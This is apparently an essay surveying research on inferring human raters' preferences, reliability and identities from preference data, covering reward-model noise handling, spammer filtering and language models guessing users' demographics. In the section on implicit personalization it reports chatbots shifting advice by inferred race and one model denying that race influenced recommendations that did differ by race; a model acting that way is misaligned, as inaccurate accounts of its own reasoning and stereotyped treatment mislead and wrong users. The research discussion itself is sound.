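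Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. This version is "easy" because there is no shortage of data, but Christiano argues, without offering a proof, that the problem is still wide open. A developer who only wants to imitate the person can look for the model that predicts them most accurately. Doing better than the person also requires deciding which parts of their behavior express their values and which are errors, and predictive accuracy can't be used to decide that. Christiano allows that the approach works in narrow areas where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another, but not designing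 a city.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The behavior is π = p(R). They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. One such planner produces π regardless of what the person wants.

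The natural reply is that a good explanation should also be simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and show that three absurd accounts come out about as simple as any account can be. Applied to a rater, they would be:

- The rater wants nothing and clicks this way regardless.
- The rater wants exactly what they click and never makes a mistake.
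- The rater wants the opposite of everything they click and fails every time.

Each account needs only a description of the clicks plus a few short instructions. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses both the rater's wants and the planner.

These results assume that the observer already knows the person's complete behavior, and that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they label this a conjecture. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which behavior alone can't supply.

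A language model is unlikely to suggest that the tenancy rater wanted the full page but chose a different answer because they always act against their own wishes. It has learned from human writing what people tend to want. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree in their judgments of one another, and infer that they share assumptions of this kind. The theorems don't show that a language model's guesses are bad, but they do show that part of every guess comes from something other than the rater's behavior. That part may fit some raters better than others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

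### Assumptions that make the inference work

Researchers can learn a good deal about a person if they make the right assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. In place of people, they used simulated agents that moved around a grid with rewards on seven squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them.

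The method assumes that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. The reversed twin still fits under that assumption, so the method needs another. One version is given the true rewards on some grids, and the other assumes that the agent is close to rational. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals. Averaged over all the agents, the two versions scored 89.5% and 86.4%. The same system scored 67.0% when it assumed a perfectly rational agent and 79.7% when it assumed a rational agent with random noise.

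Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But it required a neural network that planned imperfectly, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's errors reduced performance far more than learning the biases improved it. When the agent was perfectly rational, an exact planner that correctly assumed this scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. They call their findings mixed, and the experiments involved no real people.

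Lang and Forré ask what a developer could infer from feedback if the developer knew what the evaluator believed. They suppose that the evaluator scores things by adding up the values of their features, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. In one example, a child gives scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 to four stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. These scores give four equations in four unknowns, which in this case have only one solution. The child likes non-linear stories (+2) and scary ones (+1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

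If the only scary story is missing, the child's scores fit any attitude to scariness. Lang and Forré show that a generalization can fill the gap. If children who like scary stories are known to dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, then her −1 for moral lessons implies +1 for scariness. That happens to be right in the example, but the method would still return +1 if this child hated scary stories, and none of her three ratings would contradict it. A language model that infers a rater's tastes from a group does something similar, usually without an explicit equation.

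The same mathematics applies to raters who miss things. Suppose an evaluator scores code samples and never notices the security flaws in them. The scores are then compatible with an evaluator who likes security flaws, and a system trained on that interpretation would add them. Adding one sample where the evaluator does notice a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the flaw in another sample.

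Lang and Forré prove the general condition for removing the remaining ambiguity, which exists when a change to the evaluator's values would alter the verdict on some possible outcome without changing any of the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the samples, taken together, cover every combination of features that can really occur. The proof assumes that the developer knows those beliefs exactly or has a model flexible enough to represent them. One option they suggest for building such a model is to prompt a language model to think like a typical human evaluator. They haven't tested this, and it would reintroduce the language model's own assumptions about evaluators.

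### Asking different questions

The best objection to the tenancy calculation is that every pair set a short answer against a long one. Hurried raters and second-language readers behave alike on such pairs, so even ten thousand of them could not tell the two apart. A better pair would offer a long answer in plain words and a short one in dense legal English. If second-language readers pick the long answer 70% of the time and hurried raters 20%, one choice of the long answer multiplies the odds of "second-language reader" by 3.5, from 3 to 5 to about 2 to 1. A second such choice raises them to about 7 to 1.

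In economic theory, *Preference Identification* (2018) gives conditions under which an experimenter can learn a person's preferences as precisely as desired from their choices in a finite number of well-chosen pairs. Learning the numerical values behind those preferences is harder. The result assumes that the person's choices follow from a preference, and it covers only what they prefer, while a hypothesis about a rater often concerns why.

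An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows both the strength and the limit of this reply. A poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to her opponent, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he has the better cards. In practice, people could tell which by watching her play when she knew his cards, but they would rely on many assumptions about people to interpret what they saw.

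New questions can distinguish only between hypotheses that someone has thought of. For example, a native speaker who hates legal jargon would also pick the long, plain answer twice. Asking new questions works best for a product with returning users, where the developer can choose what to ask next. With an old dataset, the approach works only if the same rater's ID appears on suitably varied pairs, and it doesn't work for a single anonymous click.

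### When good predictions are enough

A developer may not care which hypothesis is true. If two hypotheses predict the same choices on every question the system will ever receive, choosing the false one leaves no user worse off.

Success on familiar questions doesn't show that the description is close to the truth. Shah and colleagues ran one version of their method without first training the planner to be nearly rational. On grids with the same rewards but new walls, this version predicted the agents' moves with 62% to 73% accuracy, compared with 56% to 64% for the version with that training. Yet a planner pursuing the goals this version inferred would have collected only 2.6% of the available reward, compared with 86.4% for the other version's goals. Presumably the wrong goals and the wrong planner compensated for each other in the predictions. A developer trying to help people achieve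 what they want would keep the inferred goals and use a better planner, which here would have done almost no good.

Something similar can happen with the tenancy rater. "Short of time" and "second-language reader" predict the ratings equally well as long as every pair contrasts a short answer with a long one. Suppose the chatbot then has to explain a tax letter, and the short answer relies on the letter's official wording. If the rater was a second-language reader but the model described them as hurried, they get the short answer, which they can't use.

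### Keeping several hypotheses

A developer can keep every description of the rater, weighted by its probability, instead of picking the most likely one. *P-GenRM* does roughly this by averaging over several personas. After a rater has chosen the short answer ten times, a model that commits to "short of time" gives an 80% probability that the rater will pick the short, dense answer in the new kind of pair. A model that also keeps the second-language reader hypothesis, at 30%, gives about 61%. Keeping both hypotheses lowers the surprise from 2.3 bits to 1.4 if the rater picks the long, plain answer, and raises it only from 0.3 to 0.7 if the rater picks the short one.

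A developer who keeps both hypotheses also has a reason to try an answer that is short and plain, which would suit either rater.

The probabilities are no better founded than before, though. The 62% and 37% are still the model's priors with carelessness taken out, so if those priors are skewed, the probabilities will be too. Any hypothesis that nobody listed has a probability of zero, which no rating can raise. If the rater picked the two-line answer because the long one had a condescending tone, all three hypotheses are wrong, yet after ten ratings the model still assigns the first two a combined probability of more than 99%.

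## Discounting ratings because of a guessed motive or defect

A wrong guess about a rater's motive or reliability can do more damage than a wrong guess about taste, because it can cancel or even reverse the rating. Statisticians were estimating the reliability of observers decades before anyone asked a language model about raters.

### Estimating reliability from the ratings alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their method alternates between estimating the answers from the error rates and the error rates from the answers until the estimates stop changing.

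Huang and colleagues apply this to preference pairs. Each rater j has a table of probabilities C, in which the entry for t and k is the chance that the rater gives label k when the true preference is t. The labels are A, B and tie. The first step computes the probability that the true preference on pair i is t, given everyone's votes y:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

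Here π_t is the share of pairs whose true preference is t. The second step recalculates each rater's table by counting how often they gave each label, weighting each pair by γ.

Suppose three raters start with an estimated accuracy of 80%, ties are impossible, and A and B are equally likely to be better. Two raters vote for A and one for B, so the probability that A is better is 80%. The next accuracy estimate credits the rater who chose B with 0.2 of a correct answer and the other two with 0.8 each. If the same rater is often in the minority, their estimated accuracy falls and their votes count for less, including on pairs where they were right.

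This works well when the questions have right answers and most raters are trying. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model, in which a rater either copies the true label on each item or "spams", answering from a fixed habit such as always choosing the first option. On three language tasks with expert answers, the resulting trust scores correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each rater got right, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other raters. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge the "circular problem" that only someone who already had the correct labels could be sure whom to trust. They keep every rater and weight them differently, and they warn against deleting the raters who agree least with the rest. Each deletion raises agreement among those who remain, whether or not the deleted rater was any good,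 and there is no natural point to stop until one rater is left.

For reward models, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use the same model of attention as Cai and Li, in which the rater considers the pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Combined with the Bradley-Terry scores, this gives

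$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \eta\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

If η is 0.8, even a response that scores far below the alternative has a 10% chance of being chosen, so a surprising click no longer causes a large change in the scores. If η is 0, the scores drop out of the formula and the reward model learns nothing from the click.

The right formula depends on the defect. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* assigns each rater a level of competence within the Bradley-Terry model, so that a less competent rater errs mainly when the two options are close in quality. Flipping-Aware DPO, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, assigns each pair its own probability that something reversed the rater's intended choice.

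Estimates of raters' reliability can improve training. When Huang and colleagues used them to select and weight pairs for DPO, a Llama 8B model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs that raters had said they were least confident about achieved about half that gain and required no reliability estimates.

But the improvement in training doesn't show that the low-scoring raters were careless. In one of the two datasets, Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores went mainly to people who had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate. The other dataset has no rater IDs, so they treated all ratings in the same list position as coming from one rater. Training improved there too, although these "raters" may not correspond to actual people. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that estimates reliability in a similar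 way, describes its scores as model estimates rather than independent measures of accuracy.

### When a language model supplies the motive

A reliability score measures how often a rater's labels differ from the ones the method inferred, but not why they differ. It requires many ratings from the same person, usually on pairs that others have also rated. But a language model can read the two answers in a pair and propose a motive after a single rating.

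A model benefits from reading the answers. It might find an error in the long tenancy answer that only a housing lawyer would catch, and infer that most raters' approval is weak evidence of the answer's accuracy. The same raters could still be reliable on tone. Lang and Forré want to reinterpret feedback in roughly this way, which isn't possible with a single reliability score for each rater.

Each guessed motive or defect implies a different remedy. Calling a rater "careless" suggests deleting the rating, "hostile" suggests reversing it, "ignorant" suggests ignoring it on questions of fact, and "biased" suggests correcting for whatever the rater is supposed to favor. In the Dawid-Skene method, a rater's labels count in reverse only if the rater seems to be wrong more often than right over many pairs. But if a language model labels one click "hostile", that label may be the only basis for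 reversing the rating.

Human researchers guess at motives too. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) excluded participants who gave every explanation the same score, on the grounds that they either could not tell the explanations apart or "did not bother" to. If they could not, the explanations might be at fault. Anyone with the data can at least see the repeated score, whereas a single click for the short tenancy answer shows no such pattern.

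### How the model's error becomes suspicion of the rater

Suppose a model is 95% sure that response A is better, and the rater picks B. Careful raters pick the better response 90% of the time, careless ones 50%, and 20% of raters are careless. A careful rater can pick B by mistake if A is better, or correctly if B is better, and the combined probability is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. For a careless rater it is 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives

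$$P(\text{careless} \mid B) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.14} = \frac{0.10}{0.212} \approx 0.47$$

The estimated probability of carelessness rises from 20% to about 47%, entirely because of the model's confidence in A. The same click would have left the probability at 20% if the model had been equally confident in both responses, and would have lowered it to 13% if the model had been 95% confident in B.

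Now suppose the model is wrong and B is better. A careful rater will pick B nine times out of ten and come under suspicion each time because of the model's error. If the model makes the same mistake about tenancy law on three pairs, a rater who knows the law and disagrees with the model every time reaches 92%, as long as the calculation treats the three disagreements as independent.

The developer thus treats disagreement with the model as evidence against the rater and removes the ratings that could correct the model.

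The error comes from judging each rater separately against a fixed 95% confidence in A and deleting the suspects' ratings. Under Bayes' rule, the click for B should also reduce the model's confidence in A, from 95% to 81%. If a second rater independently picks B, it falls to 48%, and after a third it is 17%. By then the suspicion of each rater has dropped back to 19%, slightly below where it started. If the three ratings are deleted instead, the model is still 95% sure of A, and the training data contain no sign that anyone disagreed.

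*Clean First, Align Later* comes close to this when it deletes or reverses a label because an LLM judge scored the rejected response higher. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) instead updates the model's judgment during training. It estimates the probability that each label is correct, then uses these probabilities as weights to update both the language model and the estimates of the raters' reliability. It repeats this cycle, aiming for the model and the reliability estimates to improve each other. Enough consistent dissent can still change the model's judgment, but a small group that is right about something the majority gets wrong is less likely to change it, because each round can reduce the weight of the group's ratings before they have had much effect.

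### Evidence of carelessness that doesn't depend on the model's opinion

Some raters are careless, and a developer who counts every rating equally lets them dilute everyone else's. But carelessness often leaves evidence that doesn't depend on which response is better. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for generated videos, recorded how often raters pressed play. Someone who played none of the videos can't have judged them. The project combined this with three other signals, including distance from other raters' scores, and removed raters only when several signals were abnormal. It still removed 107 of 459 raters.

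Gold questions, which have an obvious answer known in advance, also provide evidence about whether a rater is careless. Suppose careful raters get them right 98% of the time and careless raters 50%. One wrong answer raises the probability that a rater is careless from 20% to 86%, while five correct answers in a row lower it to below 1%. If a rater who has passed all five then picks B when the model is 95% confident that A is better, the probability rises only to about 3%. Gold questions can therefore identify careless raters and also give the developer good reason to count a careful rater's disagreement. But the answers must be obvious, because a question whose "right" answer is the developer's opinion tests whether raters agree with the developer.

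Liu and colleagues examined how far expert checks could replace such questions. On three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to judge reliably whether the rater was careful, even under optimistic assumptions, because most of the pairs were close calls. For someone who rates 1,000 pairs a week, that is a large share of the work. Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice. A rater who considers a share η of pairs carefully gives the same answer both times with probability

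$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of their answers and a pure guesser 50%. No one else's opinion enters into it, so an unusual but steady taste doesn't count against the rater.

This test assumes that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the response on the left would repeat every answer and look careful, unless the developer swaps the two responses the second time. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of image attractiveness ratings, therefore flagged both people whose repeated ratings of the same image differed unusually widely and people who gave nearly everything the same rating. Using these two criteria and a third, it excluded 16 of 145 raters.

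### What quality filters remove

Many projects also filter by agreement. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) placed five gold questions among each rater's 50 tasks, but it also excluded people who gave the same response to over 80% of tasks or disagreed with the majority on over 60%. These rules reduced 1,149,144 annotations to 480,412. A further filter dropped sets of questions on which raters agreed too little, and average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Some increase was inevitable, as Hovy and colleagues' warning implies, so we can't tell from it how many of the excluded people were careless.

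Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. Only two of 22 candidate datasets had kept the ratings of known spammers, which the test required. In one, DICES, 123 people had rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of them as spammers. The other was a survey that asked 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, about their work. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE's trust score, by average agreement, and by CrowdTruth, a method that penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items, then removed the lowest-ranked raters step by step.

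The filters were most accurate when they removed only the lowest 2–4% of raters. On the survey, none of them classified people more accurately than removing no one. Removing more than about 5% moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters with every method, and the filters generally reduced the variety of opinion, CrowdTruth most of all. Yet spammers made up 15% of one group and 19% of the other, so a developer who tried to remove them all this way would also lose many honest people with unusual views.

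Most spammers rated much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. In tests with artificial spammers, all three methods caught random clickers well. CrowdTruth and the agreement measure failed to catch spammers who always gave the most common answer, because many other raters chose it too. So an honest rater can look more erratic than a spammer on subjective questions.

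This evidence is limited because neither dataset contains preference pairs, and the spammer labels are themselves judgments, although the people who made them used attention checks and other data besides the ratings. The study also measured the loss of minority opinions, not of minority groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped many majority verdicts on harm. This shows that filtering raters can change what a model learns, but it doesn't show which verdicts were better.

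### Evidence and authority

Losing unusual opinions matters less if the question has a right answer. *Minority Reports* (2025) predicts which image labelers will disagree with the eventual majority and cancels their assignments. In simulations, this avoided 35% of the repeated labels and barely changed the majority's verdicts. That is an efficient use of money for checking whether a picture contains a bicycle, but if raters are judging which joke is offensive, it removes the people whose answers would have shown that opinions differ.

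Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might have to listen to raters. Raters may be applying the developer's judgment to more cases than the developer has time for, in which case the developer can overrule them freely. They may be providing evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that who they are gives the developer a reason to act on their choice, whether or not it is correct.

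InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings. OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing raters. The cutoff suited that purpose, but Coyne argues that it would make no sense for a developer who presented raters as representatives of the public. Agreement among raters is also the wrong test if their ratings are meant to show how a population's views vary.

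If ratings are evidence of a fact, a correct guess that the rater is ignorant or biased is in principle a reason to discount the rating, because either would make it less informative. If the rater is entitled to decide, ignorance and bias are much weaker reasons. Elections, for example, count the votes of people who haven't read the manifestos. Carelessness is different if the rater never looked at the responses, because then there was no decision to respect. This is another reason to look for evidence of carelessness, such as an unplayed video, instead of inferring it from the choice itself.

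The argument from authority applies only in limited cases. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has any authority over a chatbot used by millions. Only a random or representative group could have it, and probably only if the developer had agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Few groups of paid raters meet those conditions. Even a group that meets them must stay within a reasonable reading of the question, so it couldn't declare a recipe for poison harmless. But a developer who removes members for disagreeing makes the group less representative, which undermines its authority. A user rating answers to their own questions has a simpler claim to authority, at least over how long those answers should be.

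Most clicks combine several kinds of judgment. The tenancy rater may have been judging both whether the stated deadline was correct, which is a matter of fact, and whether two lines were enough for their own use, which is up to them. A developer who discards the click because the rater doesn't know tenancy law also discards the preference for brevity. Coyne recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality. The developer could then discount this rater's view of the deadline and still count their preference for a short answer.

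## Stereotypes in guessing a person's identity from what they write or choose

A model that guesses the tenancy rater "reads English as a second language" is inferring the person's group from what the person did, which it doesn't need to do to call a rater careless. Such a guess can be wrong even if the generalization behind it is true.

If a rater comments that they learned English at school in Lisbon, a model that infers they are a second-language reader is almost certainly right. If 80% of the people who use a certain phrase are second-language readers, an estimate of 80% is also sound, although one in five of these people is not a second-language reader. The guess is stereotyped if the model treats the phrase as much stronger evidence than it is, or if the phrase has no connection with the group. A stereotyped guess may still be true of this rater, so one correct guess doesn't show that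 the model had good grounds for it.

### A cue that is twice as common in a small group

Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters read English as a second language, and 40% of them pick the short tenancy answer. Only 20% of the other 900 do. The choice is then twice as common in the small group, but 40 second-language readers make it and so do 180 other people. Of the 220 raters who picked the short answer, 82% are outside the group. In terms of odds:

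$$\frac{P(\text{second-language} \mid \text{short})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{short})} = \frac{0.4}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{2}{9}$$

The click is evidence, since it raises the probability from 10% to 18%, but writing "second-language reader" in a persona is a mistake because it treats 18% as 100%. A single cue would have to be nine times as common in the group to raise the probability to 50%. Four independent cues, each twice as common in the group, would also be enough, giving odds of 16 to 9 in favor of membership. But four choices of short answers are not independent cues if the person simply likes short answers.

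Using the cue to label people can be less accurate than ignoring it. If a developer labels everyone who picked the short answer a second-language reader and everyone else a native speaker, 760 of the 1,000 labels are correct. Labeling everyone a native speaker would make 900 labels correct, but it would miss every second-language reader.

### What models can infer from prose

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first broad study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. They found that anonymizing the text did not effectively prevent these inferences.

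Newer work uses longer records. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) is based on complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their age, gender and country. Llama 3.3 70B filtered out messages in which users described themselves, then guessed these attributes from the rest. The researchers scored its guesses by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a group and is usually right when it names that group. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always naming the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

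The errors were uneven, with Llama mistaking 165 of the 360 women for men and identifying none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella found four recurring stereotypes in 600 of its written explanations: it associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and up-to-date interests with young people.

Lopsided errors don't prove stereotyping on their own. Two-thirds of these users were men and only 6% were 45 or over, so even a perfectly calibrated model that had to pick one label would miss many women and most older people. The mistakes about country are stronger evidence of stereotyping. Llama guessed the wrong country for about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians, often placing them in the United States or Britain. A model that doesn't know where the users live might reasonably take fluent English as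 a sign that someone is American, but programming skill is a poor reason to conclude that someone doesn't live in Nigeria or Pakistan.

Political views are harder to infer from a single text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on nonpolitical topics, where random guessing scores 0.5. On the debating site Debate.org, it scored 0.619 from one text and 0.685 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user. On Reddit, the same step raised the score from 0.606 to 0.799. GPT-4o guessed nearly as well from posts about religion as from posts about politics, but less well from posts about sports, music and fashion. Its lowest-confidence guesses were about as good as random guessing, so a developer could at least discard those.

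The most relevant test used actual raters, the participants in PRISM, who talked to several chatbots and continued with the one whose answer they preferred. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, one PRISM conversation at a time and had it choose an option for each of seven attributes. Their measure is equivalent here to the percentage of correct guesses.

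| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the simple strategy on two of the seven attributes, one of which was English proficiency. This gives little support to the guess about the tenancy rater, because Kimi could see these people's writing, while the tenancy rater provided only clicks.

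### Guesses that nobody asked for

Models also adjust their answers to a user's apparent identity without being asked, which researchers call implicit personalization. A model that writes hypotheses about raters may draw on the same associations, even if it is told not to mention race or gender.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates and gave them to three small open models. In each conversation, a simulated user asked for advice over six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's group from the model's internal activity. After stereotypically Asian topics, the probe predicted an Asian user in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Even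 when users had stated their gender, the probe on Llama predicted the wrong one in up to 38.6% of cases after they discussed things associated with another gender. Yet when the user asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group.

Few real conversations contain six stereotyped topics in a row, which may explain why Kimi did so much worse on PRISM. In the PRISM study, a conversation's topic predicted a model's later advice better than the user's group did. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between groups but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

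*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven chatbots with about 120,000 synthetic requests for advice on universities and neighborhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, while others only hinted at it through dialect or through things associated with a racial group, which the chatbots had helped to list. These associations shifted the recommendations towards places where more people of that race live or study, while dialect had little effect. The researchers also asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet told Black users that it had not, the neighborhoods it had suggested were on average 17.1% Black, compared with 12.5% for users who gave no sign of their race.

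Dialect did affect the reasons that the chatbots gave. When advising users about universities, they mentioned opportunities for part-time work more to those who wrote in a Black dialect, and lenient admissions more to those who wrote in a Hispanic dialect, although all the users had described similar grades and worries about cost. So a persona that never mentions race can still include needs that a model assumed because of the person's race.

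The effect of a demographic cue depends on its form. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues signaled race or gender through names, dialect, past conversations or a plain statement in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, and measured how each cue changed a model's answers. The changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but changes for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different cues. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, two cues showed racial gaps in opposite directions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that conclusions about personalization depend on the cue.

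Of the cues, past conversations most resemble a rater's record, and these came from real raters in PRISM and a similar dataset. From them, the models inferred that a Black user was Black less than 2% of the time. But when a model did infer a race, that inference affected its responses more than the race the researchers had signaled. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred that a user was Black rather than White, while the signaled race had no significant effect. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a wrong guess can change how a model treats someone just as a correct one would.

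One opinion can also lead a model to assume others. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems and found that the systems infer a user's overall ideology, so they may accommodate it on topics that haven't come up. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found a similar effect in a small study with three invented users. After ChatGPT learned two users' views on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, its answers to other questions mentioned the economy more often to the conservative user and democracy more often to the liberal one. In the same way, a model guessing who a rater is could attribute a whole set of opinions to someone who prefers one answer about gun control.

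### Better personalization, more stereotypes

Useful personalization may be hard to separate from stereotyping. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept spoken questions. To measure stereotyping, it had each model choose between a stereotypical continuation and one that contradicted the stereotype, when the speaker's age or gender was irrelevant. To measure personalization, it explicitly asked for an answer suited to the speaker. Models that personalized better by gender also tended to make more stereotyped choices. The pattern for age was weaker, and eight models are too few for a firm conclusion.

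The researchers also stated the speaker's age or gender in the prompt. Personalization improved, but stereotyped choices rose by 20.1 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9.2 for young ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni recognized 88% of elderly voices, yet it chose the stereotype only 53% of the time from the voice alone, compared with 85% when it also had the written label. A hypothesis about a rater also puts an identity into words. The labels in this study were correct, but a guessed label could trigger the same associations about someone it doesn't fit.

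### When the only cue is a choice

Most of this evidence concerns people who wrote something, but many raters only compare texts written by others. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) sorts the signals of a user's identity into surface markers (such as names), writing style, and stated identity, none of which covers a rater's choice between two answers.

The prompt in a preference pair may contain all three, but they needn't belong to the rater. In the Community Alignment Dataset, which Neplenbroek and colleagues also used, about three-quarters of the English conversations began with one of 560 ready-made prompts. In one of these prompts, a self-described coffee lover is looking for cafes in Pondicherry. A model that took this for the rater's own words would describe any rater who used it as a coffee lover in Pondicherry.

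Guessing identity from purchases is closer to the tenancy rater's situation, because the cue is what people chose. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) gave five models the Amazon purchases of 3,449 Americans, with an average of 272 items each, and asked whether each buyer was a man or a woman. The F1 scores were between 0.67 and 0.70, in a sample split almost evenly between the sexes. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes lowered the scores by less than 0.01 on average and made the explanations more cautious, but stereotyped associations remained. Some contradicted the data. For example, all five models linked DVD players and vehicle lift kits with men, although women in the sample bought them more often. A few such reversals may be due to chance, since the comparison covered many product categories, some with only a few dozen entries.

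If 272 purchases support only moderately accurate guesses about gender, a guess based on one click should be much less accurate. In the example with 1,000 raters, the uncertainty about whether a rater belongs to the group is 0.469 bits before the click. Learning which answer the rater picked reduces it by 0.013 bits on average, or about 3%.

A long series of clicks by one person can reveal more if the questions divide people along group lines. Sorensen and colleagues used a political survey with such questions, but their ratings of offensive chatbot replies didn't divide people this way, so a model could hardly have inferred anyone's age or race from those ratings.

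Models therefore shouldn't be expected to guess as accurately from clicks as from long chat histories, but they could well apply the same stereotypes, because with less evidence about a rater, a guess depends more on what the model already associates with each group. It is less clear which way the errors would go. With little evidence, Kimi mostly guessed the largest group, which would overlook minority raters rather than wrongly assign other raters to minorities. A prompt that requires an explanation for a particular click may instead push a model to guess a distinctive trait, because "an ordinary rater" wouldn't explain the click.

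### Distorted data and wronged workers

Suppose the developer labels all 220 people who picked the short answer as second-language readers. The training data would then show second-language readers choosing the short answer every time, although 60% of the real ones preferred the full page and were mislabeled as native speakers. The error comes from using the choice to assign the label, and it would remain even if the choice were a much stronger cue.

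A guess about a rater's identity can harm the rater even when it is right. Suppose a paid rater consistently prefers answers that treat fasting as a religious duty, and a model writes "probably a practicing Muslim" next to the rater's ID. If the guess is right, the training data may be fine, but the company holds a record of the worker's religion, which the worker never disclosed. Repeated careful choices about insulin doses could create a similar record about someone's health. If the guess is wrong, the company holds a false record that could affect how it treats the worker. The researchers studied in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) could edit a tool's profiles of them, some of which overstated their expertise, but the worker has no chance to correct the record. Zaman and Garimella describe a similar division among chatbot users, in which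 people who match a model's assumptions lose their privacy and the others get an identity that isn't theirs. Their results show that deleting names and self-descriptions isn't enough to prevent this.

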